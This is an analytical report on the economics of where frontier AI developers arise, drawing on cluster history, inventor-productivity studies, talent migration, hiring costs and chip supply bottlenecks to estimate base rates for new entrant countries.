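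Copying an institution from a successful cluster has a worse record. Frederick Terman, the Stanford engineer and provost whom many credit with Silicon Valley's rise, tried to repeat it elsewhere. New Jersey, Texas and South Korea all hired him as a consultant, according to Jason Heppler's notebook (2017), which summarises work by the historians Leslie and Kargon. In 1965, New Jersey businessmen commissioned him to plan a university that would bring high-tech growth to the region. The plan failed despite the backing of Bell Laboratories, one of the world's best industrial laboratories. Leslie and Kargon told Newswise (*Recreating Silicon Valley Is Easier Said Than Done*) that Terman overestimated the university's importance and underestimated how hard it is to get competing firms to cooperate. Adams, in *Why Is There No Silicon Valley in New Jersey?*, adds that Terman never asked why New Jersey,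 with all its engineers, did not already have a Silicon Valley. Adams also argues that he cared less about regional growth than about using the promise of it to build the university he wanted. South Korea was Terman's last attempt and arguably his most successful.

### Spinoffs and the movement of leading centres

Some of the most successful clusters grew out of one or two companies. According to Kerr and Robert-Nicoud's summary, the economist Steven Klepper compared Detroit's car industry with Silicon Valley's chip industry and found that in both, a few important firms happened to start in the region and their employees left to found spinoffs nearby. Klepper argues that founders bring know-how from their old employer, so the best firms tend to have the best spinoffs. Founders also seldom move far from home. A region can therefore fill up with capable companies even if they gain little from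 being close together.

The location of a cluster's first good company is very important, and it can depend on chance. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on semiconductors, moved to the San Francisco area to be near his ailing mother. Engineers who left the company he started there founded Fairchild Semiconductor, and people from Fairchild went on to found Intel and AMD. Microsoft began in Albuquerque, where many of its early clients were and most of its early employees preferred to live. Bill Gates and Paul Allen moved it to Seattle because they had grown up there. Jeff Bezos later chose Seattle for Amazon.

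Klepper's account suggests that new firms are much more likely to appear where good firms already exist, as Anthropic did in AI, and that a country with one strong developer could eventually get more if employees are free to leave and can find chips and money when they do. But a very large firm can hinder this. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud cite research on "company towns", such as Rochester, New York, in the days of Eastman Kodak, where a single large firm dominated local technology and inventors tended to look for ideas inside the firm.

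Chance matters most when a new technology arrives. Leading centres have often moved when a general-purpose technology appeared, meaning one that many industries can use, such as electricity. In the United States, the lead passed from the water-powered textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, to Cleveland for electricity and steel, then to Detroit for cars, and later to Silicon Valley. The winners were rarely the obvious candidates. San Mateo County, now part of Silicon Valley, was a technological backwater for decades from the 1890s, and many other cities looked better prepared when the Valley began its rise. Detroit started with fewer carmakers than some larger cities but had become the industry's leading centre by the late 1920s, perhaps because investors, suppliers and inventors found it easier to work together in a smaller city.

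These changes took decades, though, and existing centres usually become stronger in the meantime. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud report that an index of how concentrated American patenting is in particular cities rose from 0.002 in the late 1970s to 0.028 in 2018. A forecaster should expect the leading places to stay the same over a few years, but the chance of a new one is much higher over a generation.

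### Toronto and the limits of prediction

AI is a general-purpose technology too, and in 2020 Kerr and Robert-Nicoud thought such a move might be happening. They wrote that Toronto's rapid growth as an AI centre suggested there may be limits to Silicon Valley's dominance in the field. They traced the city's position to a few researchers who had settled there well before AI became prominent. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a pioneer of neural networks.

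Toronto has not become a home for frontier developers since then, and none of the nine companies with a dated lag of less than a year is based there. The city does have Cohere, which started in 2019 and trains its own language models, mainly for business customers. But by then some of the people with Toronto's most valuable know-how had left. In 2013 Google bought a company that Hinton had started with two of his students, and one of those students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Toronto had skilled people before almost anyone else, but no local company could offer them as much as Google could.

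The broader suspicion was partly right, because the frontier spread beyond Silicon Valley to Beijing and Hangzhou. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud list the ten regions with the most "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion, that formed between 2009 and 2018. Toronto is not on the list, but San Francisco, Beijing, Seattle and Hangzhou are, and those four regions are home to all nine leading developers.

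The same paper also ranks regions by venture capital and by international patents, and Hangzhou is on neither list, so choosing the unicorn list involves some hindsight. Six of the ten regions on the unicorn list, including New York and London, do not have the headquarters of any of the nine, so the list is better for ruling places out than for predicting which will succeed.

Kerr and Robert-Nicoud warn that predicting the location of the next cluster, or creating it on purpose, "might be impossible". If Shockley's mother had lived elsewhere, the chip industry might have grown up elsewhere too. Their warning is persuasive for industries that have not yet settled anywhere, but less so for frontier AI over the next five years, because that industry already has a location and needs inputs that outsiders can often see in advance. Shockley could start with a small group of engineers, while a frontier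 developer needs large numbers of chips, a data centre and a great deal of money. Accidents can still decide which of the well-equipped places succeeds, but a place with none of these things is less likely to succeed by accident.

The warning is still a reason for a forecaster to give small probabilities to many countries instead of a large one to a favourite, and to keep some probability for a country that is on nobody's list.

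### Conditions and rough base rates

The successful clusters had several conditions in common, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- The region had more skilled people than local employers were using, or it could bring home people who had learned the trade abroad.
- At least one company grew large, which gave the region customers for suppliers and, later, founders for spinoffs.
- The first firms had paying customers, usually in other countries, and mostly avoided direct competition with the leaders. A new frontier developer cannot easily do this, unless its government buys from it or keeps foreign rivals out.
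- A new technology was opening up markets at the time.
- Public money, where it helped, went to places that already had capable firms and laboratories, or it supplied the one thing that a region lacked.

These conditions are less useful for prediction than they look, because the studies behind them over-sample successes. Bresnahan and Gambardella deliberately left out most failed regions. They argued that comparing a successful cluster with one that never took off would always show that the failure lacked many things, but not which of them mattered. Leaving out failures is reasonable for understanding how clusters work, but it omits how often a region has the right conditions and fails anyway.

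A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Luger counted science parks in at least 60 countries around 2001. The Bresnahan study found fast-growing new clusters in five places outside the United States, if Scandinavia counts as one. That gives a success rate of about 5 in 60, or 8%. Suppose that all five had plenty of skilled workers, but that 30 of the 55 other countries did too. Then

*P(success | skilled workers) = 5 / (5 + 30) ≈ 14%*.

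The figure of 30 is only an illustration. In the example, every successful cluster had skilled workers, but about six in seven attempts by countries with skilled workers fail.

The 8% rate is uncertain. The Bresnahan study was not meant to cover every success, and if it left out as many as it included, the rate would be about 17%. Some countries with a science park never made a serious effort, and some of the successes were far from the frontier. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud note that much of Bangalore's work is less advanced and more labour-intensive than that of clusters in rich countries.

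Clusters also take a long time to form. Hsinchu took about two decades to reach its 1999 size, and Luger says Research Triangle Park in North Carolina developed its main industries slowly over forty years. If 8% to 17% of countries succeed over twenty years, about 2% to 4% would succeed in any five. Only some of those clusters would be advanced enough to support a frontier developer, so 1% to 2% seems a fair starting five-year estimate for a country without one.

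| Event | Past record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one new company in an established AI region becomes a close follower or better within five years | Three of the nine leading developers started after 2020, all in such regions | Very likely, above 90% |
| A country that tries to build a technology cluster has a sizeable one within twenty years | About 5 of 60 countries, and possibly twice as many | 8–17% |
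| A given country without a close follower has one within five years | None since 2020 | 1–2% |

The estimates in the last column are judgements, and evidence about a particular country should change them substantially. Luger and Dabrowska's *Science Parks and Land Value Capture* (2012) also points out that nobody can verify what would have happened without a given park. North Carolina might have attracted a car factory to the same land and done just as well. Some of the successes in the 8% may therefore have owed little to efforts to create them.

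A low rate for each country is compatible with a fair chance that some country succeeds. If 40 countries each had a 1% chance over five years, and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

*1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%*.

Their chances are probably not independent, since most of them would depend on the same few suppliers of advanced chips and recruit from the same small group of researchers. If one country can't buy those chips or hire those researchers, many others probably can't either, which makes it more likely that none of the 40 succeeds.

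## Judging talent and know-how

Having to recruit from the same small group of researchers as everyone else hurts an entrant only if the people it can hire at home do clearly worse work, or if nobody at home knows how to do it. Marshall's theory predicts some loss, because researchers outside a technology cluster have fewer neighbours to learn from. Patent records allow an estimate of that loss, at least for ordinary inventions.

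### What inventors lose outside the cluster

The best-known estimate comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2019), which uses American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. Moretti followed 109,846 inventors, the top tenth by number of patents, because they patent often enough to track over several years. He defined a cluster as one of five research fields in one of 179 city regions, and measured its size by its share of all inventors in the field.

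In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had 26.1% of American computer science inventors, about 867 times as many as the median region, Gainesville in Florida. The top ten regions together had 69.3%, a larger share than in 1971, despite the spread of the internet.

Simply comparing patent counts between large and small clusters would be misleading, because better inventors may choose to live in large ones. Moretti instead compared each inventor with herself as the cluster around her changed, either because she moved or because other inventors came and went. In simplified form, his model is

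*ln y = α ln S + controls*,

where *y* is the number of patents an inventor produces in a year and *S* is the size of her cluster. The controls allow for differences between inventors and firms, and for anything that affected a whole city or a whole field in a given year. The number *α* is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an inventor's patents when the cluster grows by 1%. Moretti estimated it at 0.0676.

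Suppose that an entrant's home cluster is one-hundredth the size of the leading one. Then an inventor in the leading cluster produces more by a factor of

*100^0.0676 ≈ 1.365*,

or about 36.5%. The statistical uncertainty in the estimate gives a range of roughly 20% to 55%. Put the other way, the inventor in the small cluster produces about 27% less. If AI development slowed in proportion, a job that took six months in San Francisco would take a little over eight months there. An entrant could offset the loss by hiring about 37 extra people for every hundred, provided that they were as good as the rest.

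That penalty seems too small to keep anyone out, because a state or company that can afford a frontier data centre can usually afford a third more researchers.

### The collapse of Kodak

Moretti's other evidence suggests a much larger penalty. In 1996 the photographic film company Kodak employed about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital cameras then destroyed the demand for film, and the number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. The whole Rochester cluster shrank by about half. Because the cause had little to do with Rochester, the collapse was roughly a natural experiment on the city's other inventors.

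Moretti left out Kodak's inventors and everyone in photography, then compared the remaining Rochester inventors with inventors in other cities. Among inventors who patented in both 1996 and 2007, the productivity of those who started in Rochester fell by 20.6% relative to the others. When the comparison included all inventors present in each year, whether or not they were the same people, the fall was 6% to 9%.

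Moretti used the smaller fall to calculate an elasticity of 0.13 to 0.25, two to four times his main estimate. Dividing the 20.6% fall by the same decline in cluster size gives about 0.42, which is hard to believe because it would make an inventor in a cluster 100 times larger nearly seven times as productive.

There are several likely reasons for the difference:

- Kodak worked in all five research fields, so its decline affected the whole city. Moretti's main estimate deliberately removes city-wide changes, and it rises from 0.055 to 0.092 when he leaves them in (both figures are from versions without controls for firms).
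- Inventors who were still patenting after eleven years are unusually prolific, and Moretti finds that prolific inventors gain most from large clusters.
- A collapse does damage that a small cluster does not suffer in normal times. Suppliers lose a customer and working partnerships break up. Moretti also tried removing Kodak's likely suppliers. In versions with more controls, the fall among the same inventors then grew from 31% to 46%, while the fall among all inventors shrank from 9% to 6%. Lost orders may therefore explain part of the decline, but they are probably not the main cause.
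- Rochester is one city, and anything else that went wrong there between 1996 and 2007 would count as an effect of cluster size.

The Kodak figure is therefore a poor guide to the disadvantage of starting small. It is more relevant to a country with one strong developer and little other AI activity, because the country's other AI firms would probably suffer too if that developer failed.

### Whether the effect is real

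Wiebe (2026) found two serious faults in Moretti's case that cluster size causes the extra patents. Moretti had checked whether inventors were already improving before they moved to a larger cluster, which would suggest that large clusters attract inventors whose output is already rising. His calculation left out the change in cluster size that came from the move, and when Wiebe included it, moving had no effect. Moretti had also used the growth of local firms' laboratories in other cities to isolate changes in cluster size that began elsewhere. A coding error made his program compare different cities instead of the same city in successive years, and the corrected result is not statistically significant. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's article, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026.

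Wiebe does not claim to have shown that clusters have no effect, since errors in recording who moved could also hide an effect. His blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists ten problems. None is specific to the Kodak comparison, but the faulty data preparation slightly affects every result.

Two of the smaller corrections in Wiebe's appendix to *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* matter for entrants. Moretti had found about the same elasticity in clusters of every size, but the corrected elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest. If the relationship is causal, adding researchers to a tiny cluster barely raises its members' productivity, and the gains come only once the cluster is large. That fits Duranton and Kerr's view that nobody gains much by going first. Wiebe also finds that patents from larger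 clusters receive fewer citations each, so part of the extra output may be low-value patents that firms file for use in lawsuits.

Newer research supports a causal effect by a different method. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, studied about 1.28 million American inventors between 1977 and 2009 and recorded 9,178 moves by inventors in the top 5%. Some of these inventors moved because state income taxes differed, and a tax rate in New Jersey should not directly affect how inventive people are in California. Murata and Nakajima used the tax differences to predict how many top inventors would arrive in each place, then measured the effect on inventors already living there. One additional arrival raised local patenting by about 6%, and by about 4% among local inventors who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor invented anything with the newcomer. Some of the knowledge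 therefore seems to spread through the town, as Marshall thought.

The percentages cannot apply to every arrival in the largest clusters, one of which received 81 top inventors in one year. They are probably more relevant to mid-sized clusters, where one good recruit makes a noticeable difference. They also suggest that policy can help, because Murata and Nakajima attribute 72.5% of the effect of state tax differences on local patenting to top inventors moving.

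| Estimate | Elasticity | Output per inventor in a cluster 100 times larger | Time outside it for a six-month job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti, inventors of all levels | 0.018 | 1.09 times | 6.5 months |
| Wiebe's rebuilt sample, top tenth | 0.059 | 1.31 times | 8 months |
| Moretti, top tenth | 0.068 | 1.37 times | 8 months |
| Moretti, computer science only | 0.187 | 2.4 times | 14 months |
| Moretti, Kodak comparison | 0.13–0.25 | 1.8–3.1 times | 11–19 months |
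| Moretti, top 1% | 0.250 | 3.2 times | 19 months |

The last two columns apply the calculation above to each elasticity. They assume that AI development slows as much as patenting does, which nobody has tested. The delay on one six-month job is about two weeks at the low end and about two months with Moretti's main estimate, and either would still leave an entrant at the frontier. At the high end the delay is about a year, which would put the entrant far behind the frontier. The delay would also grow with each new model if the entrant had to discover everything for itself.

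### Why patents are an imperfect guide to frontier models

The small penalty for ordinary inventors may understate the problem for a frontier developer. One reason is that the researchers who decide how to spend a large training budget probably resemble the top 1% of inventors more than the average one. Moretti's elasticity is 0.250 for the top 1% and 0.018 for inventors of all levels, and he could not distinguish the lower figure from zero. Wiebe's criticisms apply to both figures, so the gap is suggestive at best.

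Another reason is that Moretti's data include inventors only in years when they filed a patent. The estimates therefore measure how much more a working inventor produces in a larger cluster, not whether a place has anyone who can do the work, which is often the more important question for a country trying to reach the frontier.

A frontier model is also a joint product, while most patents are separate pieces of work by a few people. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that when a product depends on many steps, small weaknesses multiply. He called this the O-ring theory, after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose that a model depends equally on data preparation, pretraining, post-training and serving, and that an isolated team does each of them 27% less well. Then the result would be

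*0.73⁴ ≈ 0.28*,

or less than a third as good as the leader's. Real projects are more forgiving than this, because a strong team can correct some of another's mistakes. But it shows how a modest loss per person could become a large loss for the whole project.

Other differences favour the entrant. AI researchers publish far more than inventors did in the 1980s, and a company can open an office inside the leading cluster. The evidence suggests that working outside the cluster slows an ordinary researcher but does not stop a determined entrant, though a shortage of the few people who have already built frontier models could.

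### How know-how moves between firms

People carry tacit knowledge with them, so the rules on changing jobs affect how fast it spreads. A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars someone from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Michigan provides better evidence because it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that, after the change, inventors in Michigan changed jobs about 8% less often than inventors in states that still banned the clauses.

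In AI, non-competes do harm mainly through delay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. In a year, OpenAI and Anthropic put out about seven releases, and much of what a departing researcher knew goes out of date. A British spinoff therefore starts with a handicap that a Californian one doesn't have. The handicap isn't decisive, since China has produced several close followers even though its law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff.

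Immigration brings in know-how from farther away, as it did when engineers returned to Hsinchu. Policy can quickly make immigration harder. In September 2025 the American government imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

Running a large training job is the hardest skill to acquire without such people. Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 chips in 2021 and 2022, illustrates the difficulty. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service for repair. Training also became unstable at times, and the engineers had to decide whether to go back to an earlier saved version, change the learning rate, or wait. Current runs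 use many times more chips. A team can learn to make these decisions from its own mistakes, but each mistake uses expensive computing time, so an entrant with few chips can learn less this way.

### Where the founders of new laboratories came from

Klepper's theory that founders bring know-how from their old employers closely fits the American and European AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research there, and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The founders already knew how to plan a large training run when they started the company.

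| Laboratory | Started | Where the founders had worked | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | 2021 | OpenAI | At the frontier |
| xAI, San Francisco Bay Area | 2023 | Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft | Led one index in July 2025, no clear reading since |
| Mistral, Paris | 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta's Paris laboratory | Near the open-weight front in December 2023, not since |
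| Moonshot AI, Beijing | 2023 | Google, Meta, Chinese AI companies | At the frontier, or a close follower on stricter tests |
| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund | Close follower |
| Safe Superintelligence, Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | 2024 | OpenAI, Apple | No dated lag |
| Reflection AI, New York | 2024 | Google DeepMind | No dated lag |
| Thinking Machines Lab, San Francisco | 2025 | OpenAI, Meta | No dated lag |

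xAI had eleven founders besides Elon Musk, most of them from Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it topped Epoch AI's index about two years after it started. At least half of the original twelve had left by February 2026. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on the first Llama model at the laboratory Meta opened in Paris in 2015. Mistral released its first model within six months. France had no frontier company of its own at the time, but a foreign company had been training people there for eight years.

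Experienced founders do not guarantee success. Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept, Inflection, Mistral and xAI all started between 2021 and 2023, had founders from leading American or British laboratories, and set out to train their own large models. Of the six, only Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier. In 2024, Google hired the founders and many of the staff of Character.AI, Amazon did the same with Adept, and Microsoft did so with Inflection. All six start-ups probably had enough know-how to begin, so chips, money and customers better explain why they fared differently.

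The free movement of staff that lets spinoffs form in California also makes it easy for larger rivals to dismantle them by hiring their people. Meta hired Daniel Gross, a founder of Safe Superintelligence, in 2025, and later Andrew Tulloch, a founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Two other Thinking Machines founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Founders' pedigree may also matter less than it appears to from the record. Investors prefer founders from famous laboratories, so companies with such founders have more money for chips as well as more know-how. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its launch, with no product. Among American start-ups, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from know-how and how much from easier access to money.

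### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek is the most important counterexample because it came close to the frontier without founders from an American laboratory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and ran a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* reports that 197 of the 211 researchers Zegart and Johnston could analyse had worked or studied at a Chinese institution. More than half had never left China for work or study. Only 24% of contributors had any link to the United States, and Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of those had spent just one year there.

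Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution (2026), adding two newer papers. The number of authors had grown to 356. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most had gone back.

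This is strong evidence that a company can come close to the frontier without large numbers of people from OpenAI or Google, but weaker evidence that foreign experience doesn't matter. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten (32%) have spent their whole careers in China, compared with 53.5% of the wider group, so the core researchers seem to be more international than the rest. The gap could be smaller if the affiliations of some core members are unknown. The 80 researchers with any American affiliation are also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, although most of them now work in China.

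In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's core group already averaged more than 1,500 citations, although popular accounts described the company's staff as inexperienced young graduates. The whole group's median rose from 249 to 681 over the following year, but citations are a weak measure here because many of the new ones are to DeepSeek's own famous papers.

Less has been published about Moonshot, and most of it concerns the founders. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, working at Google and Meta along the way. He and Zihang Dai were lead authors of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two influential language models of 2019. Dai later co-founded xAI. Another Moonshot founder, Wu Yuxin, had also worked at Meta and Google. Moonshot trained much of its staff in China, but its leaders brought some of their know-how from America,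 which puts it somewhere between DeepSeek and a typical spinoff.

China had been building up this talent for a long time. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 that trained many people who later led Chinese AI companies and university groups. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua in 2019. By 2023 a new company in Beijing or Hangzhou could hire experienced people without recruiting abroad. DeepSeek therefore shows what a large country can do after twenty-five years of investment in research, and is a poor precedent for a country starting now with a few hundred specialists.

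### Where AI researchers work and move

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people who have produced AI research, data sets or models in selected countries, using data that leave out China. The United States had 220,520 in 2025, more than four times as many as India, which came second. The table compares some of these counts with DeepSeek's 356 authors. Net flow is arrivals minus departures, apparently per month, averaged over twelve months.

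| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | DeepSeek's 356 authors as a share | Net flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 0.2% | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | 0.7% | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 0.7% | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 1.0% | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 1.1% | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | 1.9% | +0.1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 5.4% | −2.6 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 6.0% | −1.8 |
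| Israel | 5,190 | 6.9% | −1.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | 10.4% | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 11.5% | +2.6 |

The counts include people who work on medical data or computer vision, few of whom have helped to train a large language model. They also predict output badly. South Korea produced five of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, third behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Germany is not among the countries listed, although it has eight times as many people in the count as South Korea.

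Still, the table shows that several countries have enough researchers for a DeepSeek-sized team, while in the Gulf states such a team would take about a tenth of everyone in the field. The Gulf states would have to import most of the team. Their net gain of about three people a month is slow if only a few have the right experience.

The United States has become much less attractive to AI talent. Stanford HAI reports that its net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, and that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. The United States still gains more people than any other country in the data. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, finds that AI is the only talent category in which the country is not gaining ground. BCG says it is unclear whether this is a pause or the start of a lasting change.

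For China, we have to rely on older data. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* follows researchers with papers at a highly selective AI conference, whom it treats as roughly the top fifth of the field. The share of these researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. The trend has probably continued, given that DeepSeek has been able to hire at home and migration to the United States has fallen.

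A smaller flow of talent to America does not automatically help new countries. Many who stay at home join a university or the local office of an American company. Neither creates a local frontier developer, although such an office can lead to one later, as it did with Mistral. Canada lost more people than it gained in 2025, even though it trained some of the field's most important researchers.

### What it costs to hire them

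Newcomers short of experienced people can pay to hire them, but the price has risen a great deal. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* matches the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, and this gap is five times as large as it was in 2001. As the gap has widened, researchers have become more concentrated in large, established companies. Those who move to industry publish less and patent more, so more of what they learn stays inside the firm.

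These figures cover only part of the market. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's previous models had fallen behind, but Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began, was about two months behind the frontier.

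Meta's recovery is probably the clearest evidence that money can fix a shortage of know-how in under a year. But Meta already had thousands of engineers and an enormous supply of chips, and its offices were in the same region as the people it wanted to hire. A government in another country would have to pay at least as much and persuade researchers to move their families.

The United Arab Emirates tried this on a smaller scale. A state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi hired specialists from abroad, many of them French, and in 2023 its Falcon model led a popular ranking of open-weight models. Several people who built it then left to start the company Adaptive ML in Paris and New York. Like the area around Marshall's isolated factory, Abu Dhabi had few other employers to keep specialists nearby when they wanted to do something else.

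### How many people a frontier team needs

DeepSeek is the best available guide to the minimum team size, since its staff lists are public and its models came close to the frontier. Its core team was roughly the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, and the 356 authors are roughly everyone who contributed over several years. Mistral used fewer people in 2023, when 18 signed the paper on its first model, but that model was small and the frontier has advanced a long way since.

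A reasonable estimate of the threshold is therefore a stable core of about 30 people, supported by 150 to 400 other researchers and engineers. At least a handful of the core should already have taken a large model from planning to release. That number is a guess based on the founders' histories, because no study has counted how many people had this experience when each laboratory started.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The Hoover figures describe a single company that succeeded, and nobody has made a similar count for companies with equally large teams that failed. Author lists leave out some of the staff who run the data centre and include people who contributed only briefly. DeepSeek also learned from the published work of larger laboratories, so a developer that had to lead the field would probably need more people. But AI systems now do a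 growing share of research, which may reduce the number of engineers needed more than it reduces the need for an experienced core.

Even three times this number would be about a thousand people, so a shortage of researchers is unlikely to stop a large country with good universities. A spinoff from a leading laboratory starts with its core team. Britain, France and Canada have enough skilled people, but many of those with the most useful experience work for American companies or have moved abroad, and a local developer would have to recruit them. A rich state with a small research base can pay to hire a core team, but keeping it together for the several generations of models needed to catch up is harder.

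A forecaster can learn more about an entrant from a short list of names than from the number of AI graduates in its country. The list would include people who have recently helped run a large training job, could legally join the entrant within a year, and have a reason to stay. If it has fewer than about five names, talent is probably the limiting factor, however many chips the entrant can buy. If it has thirty, the limiting factor is probably something else.

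## Counting the chips an entrant can get

An experienced team still needs chips, and in 2026 even Google could not get as many as it wanted. It had not reserved enough factory capacity to meet its production target for the year, according to reports cited in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Google has plenty of money, so an entrant's budget alone is a poor guide to how many chips it can get.

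### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to it, holding the data and feeding it to the logic die. The interposer, a thin layer of silicon underneath, connects the two with thousands of fine wires. A few companies dominate each step of production. The table lists the suppliers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and the Chinese companies named in Epoch AI's study of Huawei.

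| Step | Main companies | Home | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei |
| Fabrication of the logic die | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Chip design is the easiest step to enter, and Google and Amazon both moved into it from other businesses. But a new design doesn't add manufacturing capacity. All four American designers depend on TSMC, which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and on the same three memory makers, so the factories are the bottleneck in Teece's terms.

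Hosting a factory doesn't give a country a claim on its output, and neither a factory nor a company headquarters alone gives the government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one of those activities on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its own companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

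No country has the whole chip supply chain at home either. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*).

### Why production is slow to catch up

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power. In 2024 and 2025 the usual obstacle was electricity for data centres.

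Epoch AI's component data show that the shortage has also moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that leading AI chips need. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four companies were using nearly all of the world's HBM, which made up about two-thirds of their spending on components.

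Logic dies were easier to get, because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the dies, and could get more by outbidding phone makers. That has become harder. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run close to or above 100% since late that year, according to CNAS.

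A new factory for logic chips takes two to four years to build. A memory factory also takes several years and costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. HBM limits supply further because each gigabyte uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Manufacturers have also been cautious, with TSMC and the big memory makers investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had begun. Memory makers have reason to fear a glut, since past gluts helped cut their number from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main companies today.

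The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. But existing customers have already claimed much of the growth, leaving less for an entrant. They have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and booked a planned factory in Arizona before construction began. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, or about 40% of world output.

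In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive said supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Both companies sell the scarce products, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, so all three have some reason to stress it. But prices support their claims. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and CNAS finds that an H100 now costs more to rent than it did several years ago, although old chips normally get cheaper. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reported that demand still exceeded supply.

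### Which countries have the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

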